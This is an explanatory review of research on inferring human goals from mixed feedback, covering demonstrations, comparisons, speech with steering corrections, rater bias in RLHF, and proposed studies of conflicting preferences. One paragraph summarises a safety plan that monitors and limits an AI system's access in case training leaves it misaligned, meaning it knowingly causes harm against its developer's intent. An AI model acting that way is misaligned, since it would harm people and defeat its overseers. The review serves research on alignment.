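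Goals that nobody can assign would need a longer study. A program could secretly mark some of a person's real decisions as mistakes. Months later, researchers could give the person all the relevant facts and ask about those decisions in several different ways. If people consistently agreed with the program, and also regretted the marked decisions more than the unmarked ones, the program would have learned something about what people themselves consider mistakes. If their answers depended on how the researchers asked, there would be no stable judgement for the program to learn, and more data of the same kind would not help.

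## What experiments on combined evidence show

Combining kinds of evidence should help a machine infer a person's goals when each kind has different errors, but not when they all share the same error. Most experiments have tested only the first claim, and they follow the same pattern. A programmer writes a reward function, a simulated person gives feedback based on it, and a program tries to infer the function from that feedback. The researchers then train a robot or a game-playing program on the inferred function and score its behaviour with the original one.

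### Demonstrations and comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) taught programs to play nine video games without showing them the score. Each program first imitated an expert's play. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, and the program used the Boltzmann formula to fit a reward function to the annotator's choices. In most runs the annotator was another program that had access to the score, and in a few it was a human contractor.

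Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration, the program made no progress from comparisons alone. But in the racing game Enduro, where the expert played rather badly, adding demonstrations made the program worse. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made it much worse unless the program also counted the expert's clips as better than its own early play.

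Many later systems also learned from demonstrations first and comparisons second. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that a program trained this way may lose what it learned from the demonstrations. Their method turns all the feedback into rankings and learns from them together. It ranks good demonstrations above anything the program has done itself, and demonstrations of what not to do below it. With simulated feedback in four tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk, their method beat the two-stage method every time.

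Brown and colleagues also varied the mixture while keeping the total amount of feedback roughly constant, which is a fairer test of whether variety helps. No mixture was clearly best overall. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in one, and a mixture of everything in the last. Their new method was a clear improvement, but the case for using many kinds of feedback was weaker.

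### More kinds of feedback, or more feedback?

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten tasks, mostly robot movement and driving. The six were demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, "descriptions" that score a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. When the feedback contained no errors, the last two generally worked best, although demonstrations were better for a swimming robot. This ranking may not hold for feedback from real people, because the simulated person produced each description by averaging the true reward over a group of situations, and did so for 10,000 groups.

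To combine the six kinds of feedback, Metz and colleagues trained a reward function on each and used them as an ensemble. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a single reward function to all the feedback at once, with a separate behaviour model for each kind. For example, their simulated supervisor becomes more likely to stop a robot the longer the robot has performed worse than it could. In a lunar landing game, averaging separately trained reward functions scored 59.9, while the joint method scored 93.5. One reason for the gap is that separately trained functions can have different scales.

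The table shows how well the joint method performed with each kind of feedback alone and with all four combined. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches a program trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
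| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Swinging a two-part pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Balancing a pole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar landing | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Part of the combination's large advantage on the three grids in the table comes from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every version the same amount, a single informative kind often beat a mixture of several on the grids, although some pairs did very well. In the other tasks, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind, so variety can help even without extra feedback.

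Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when one kind of feedback is less reliable than the program assumes. In two of the grids, they made the comparisons noisier, added random errors to the ratings, or changed how readily the supervisor stopped the robot. With all four kinds of feedback available, the program kept at least 90% of its original score in each case. When the demonstrations were noisy, it kept only 38% in one grid and 50% in the other. A program that relied on demonstrations alone kept 19% and 10% in the same grids.

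This is good evidence that one source can compensate for errors in another, but the experiments did not test errors that all the sources share. Even when the researchers corrupted all four kinds of feedback at once, they did not give the simulated person a single false belief that pushed every kind in the same direction, as Bob's denial about smoking might.

Researchers can also add variety by collecting feedback in more environments, as with the driver before and after the roadworks. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that this is sometimes necessary even when kinds of feedback are mixed, because unlimited, perfect feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous if another environment offers trade-offs that the first does not.

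They then simulated a teacher who knew the true reward and chose which environments and which pieces of feedback to use. In a set of small grids, the learner lost no reward in layouts it had never seen, whether it received only demonstrations, only comparisons, only corrections or only emergency stops. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, the loss was close to zero. A learner that received the same amount of feedback, chosen at random, lost more. In these tasks, well-chosen environments removed the ambiguity without the need to mix kinds of feedback. But the teacher knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so the result is a best case and doesn't show how informative an ordinary person's feedback is.

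### Speech and a hand on the wheel

A few experiments have used real people. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined speech with physical corrections, such as turning a steering wheel, using a method simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a car is about to pass close to a traffic cone, and the driver steers away and says "Stay away from the cones!" The car's reward function is a weighted sum of features, including its distance from the cone and how well it keeps to its lane. Steering away increases the distance but worsens the lane keeping. A program that learned only from the steering would raise the weight on avoiding cones, but it would also lower the weight on keeping to the lane, which the driver didn't intend.

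The method first asks a language model which features the remark is about. The answer here is the cone and not the lane, so the program lets the weight for the cone change freely and holds the weight for the lane almost fixed. It then asks the language model how far each relevant weight should move, and how confident it is. Finally, it combines the answers with the physical correction. The change in each weight is

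(v × x + m) / (1 + v / w)

Here x is how much the correction changed the feature, m is the shift the language model suggests, v is the uncertainty about that suggestion, and w is how freely the weight may change.

Let x be 0.5 for the cone and −0.4 for the lane. For the cone, suppose m = 1, v = 0.25 and w = 1. Its weight rises by (0.125 + 1) / 1.25 = 0.9, mostly because of what the driver said. For the lane, suppose m = 0, v = 1 and w = 0.01. Its weight changes by −0.4 / 101, or about −0.004. With corrections alone and w = 1 for both, the changes would have been 0.5 and −0.4.

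If the driver had only said "Careful!", the language model's estimate would have been less certain. With m = 0.3 and v = 4, the weight for the cone would rise by (2 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.46, close to the 0.5 that the correction alone would give. The program therefore relies more on speech, and less on the driver's correction at the wheel, when the speech is specific.

In simulations, Abi Nader and colleagues found that the method cut the error in the inferred weights by more than 70% compared with physical corrections alone or a simpler use of speech. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.08 with the full method and 0.59 with corrections alone. The reduction was smaller for a robot arm, about 56%. A version that updated the weights from speech alone did about as well as the full method, but its language model still received information about what the physical correction had done, so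 it did not rely only on speech.

When fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and a microphone, the full method had a significantly lower error than speech alone or corrections alone. People said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any feature in the reward function. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the program did not learn the wrong lesson.

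The last case was a slip of the hand, although it resembles a conflict between what someone says and what they do. The researchers had shown every participant the driving style to teach, so it was clear which signal was right. Carla smokes and says she wants to quit, but nobody has given her a correct answer that would settle which of those signals is right.

### Questions about what the teaching missed

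People who demonstrate a task rarely attend to everything at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee may carefully keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a colleague. An observer who treats the demonstrations as equally reliable on both points may conclude that the mug's distance from the colleague doesn't matter.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use demonstrations to estimate which features the teacher neglected, then ask for comparisons that target those features. Their program keeps what it has learned about the laptop, discards what it has learned about the colleague, and treats irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, as unlikely to matter. The teacher then chooses between two paths that differ mainly in their distance from the colleague. In simulations, the robot's choices after five questions earned 13.0%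 more reward on average than with the standard way of choosing questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one kitchen task.

Twelve people then tried the method. Targeting the questions and telling people which feature to think about each significantly improved the inferred reward, and each made the other more effective. But the researchers gave the program the true list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the program could find them itself. They also told participants the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and the person.

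Directing people's attention to one feature hid how they would trade it off against others. If someone compares two paths only by their distance from the colleague, the answer does not show how much extra risk to the laptop they would accept to protect the colleague. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot did best after a few such questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance everything themselves. The evidence from anchoring also suggests that people's preferences are least settled on these trade-offs.

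### When the comparisons are wrong

Comparisons have errors of their own, and some would also affect other evidence. One comes from a false belief about what the machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tested this by showing some people a video of a self-driving car that drove well and others a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. Everyone then compared pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

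People who had seen the crash were more likely to favour caution (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. The analysis covered the 46 people in each group who passed attention checks, and it used only answers given with extreme confidence. A third group, who saw no video, did not differ significantly from either of the others.

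A simulation in the same work shows why such beliefs matter. A program had to cross a grid with cliffs, and in some versions it took random steps. When half its steps were random, it scored −7.4 if the simulated rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater thought none were. When none were random, it scored 7.9 with a rater who knew this and 3.5 with one who thought half were. But when 10% were random, a rater who thought none were produced a better result than one who knew the truth.

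Adding more feedback from the same person may not correct this kind of error. Someone who overestimates a car's skill may choose the clip with the faster car, tell the car to take the cliff road, and leave the wheel alone, so all three signals would reflect the same mistake. The researchers recommend showing raters how the car really drives, which would address the cause.

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the machine. In a famous example, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model trained on their comparisons would learn to rank the wrong answer higher.

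Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of such answers by changing β, the parameter for how reliably a person chooses well. Most training uses one value of β for every comparison. Their method has a language model estimate the probability D that a bias explains a particular choice, and then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

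The threshold t determines how much suspicion it takes to lower β, and k determines how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice that is probably sound (D = 0.1) gets a β of 0.98, and one that is probably biased (D = 0.9) gets 0.02. If three raters give the biased answer about Linda and one gives the sound answer, the sound answer initially has about 18 times as much influence as the three biased answers combined.

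Horter and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with their method gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the model before training and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β.

The method's success depends on how well the language model recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was close to guessing, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers gave the model 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores where it was systematically wrong, so people still had to say which answers were mistakes.

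A low β also cannot recover a preference that no rater has expressed. It reduces the weight of suspect answers but does not reverse them, so the method needs some raters who avoid the bias. With five biased answers for every sound one, accuracy fell to 53.5%.

These questions also had right answers, as the one about Linda does. Whether Carla's next cigarette is a mistake is harder to say, and using a language model to give her choice a low β would favour the view that it is. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret people's choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for errors about probability but weaker for impatience or temptation, where people disagree about which choices to trust.

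### How today's assistants combine evidence

AI assistants are the most widely used systems that learn from several kinds of human evidence. Brown and colleagues describe the usual sequence. Developers often begin by training a language model to imitate demonstrations of good answers, then train it further on people's comparisons between answers. Some fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model to score well on it, while others train the model directly on the comparisons. Some also write principles and have an AI model judge answers by them, which adds comparisons without asking more people.

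Fitting a reward function to comparisons infers something about what people want, using the same Boltzmann formula as much of IRL, but imitating demonstrations is not goal inference. The fitted reward function describes which answers a group of raters tend to prefer, not what any one user wants from life. Written principles involve even less inference, because the developers state the goals themselves. All three methods are closer to narrow value learning than to ambitious value learning.

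*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's safety plan, which has two lines of defence. The first is to use AI to help people judge what a system does, and to use those judgements in training. The second is to monitor the system and limit its access, as a company might with an employee it did not trust, so that it cannot do severe harm even if training has failed to give it the right goals. The plan defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. A developer can try to prevent misalignment in this sense without working out what each user would want on reflection, but it still has to convey its own intentions accurately.

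### A study with real conflicts

Nearly all these experiments have a true reward function because the researchers wrote one or told people what to want. This is the right way to test whether a method estimates rewards well, and the results are encouraging. A second source of evidence often helps, especially when the first is noisy or incomplete. But these experiments cannot test whether a person's goal is well defined, because the researchers supply the goal. They also cannot show which source to trust when what someone sincerely says conflicts with what they do.

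A more decisive study would recruit people whose behaviour conflicts with what they say they want, such as people who say they want to cook at home but order takeaways most evenings. Each person would use three meal-planning assistants for a month each, in random order and without knowing which was which. One would learn from their orders, one from what they said and how they compared possible weeks of meals, and one from both. All three would receive the same total amount of evidence, so that the combined version could not do better just by having more.

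Afterwards the researchers would show people a record of each month and ask in several ways which had gone best. They would also let people pay a little to keep one of the assistants, and repeat the questions six months later. If people consistently favoured the combined assistant, combining the sources would have revealed something that neither did alone. If they favoured whichever assistant they had used last, or changed their minds with the wording, they might have no settled preference for the assistants to find. The study would still rely on the normative assumption that people's later judgement of a month they have lived through deserves more trust than their orders or their plans.

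A second part of the study would test for errors that affect both what people do and what they say. The researchers could look for commuters who drive to work because they wrongly believe that the train takes twice as long. These people would drive every day and say that they preferred driving. A program would infer their preferences from their actions, from their statements, and from both together. The researchers would then tell the commuters the real journey time and see who switched. A program that simply combined the two sources would probably assign a higher probability to the commuters disliking trains than it would from either source alone. A better program would treat their beliefs about the journey as uncertain and ask them how long they thought the train took.
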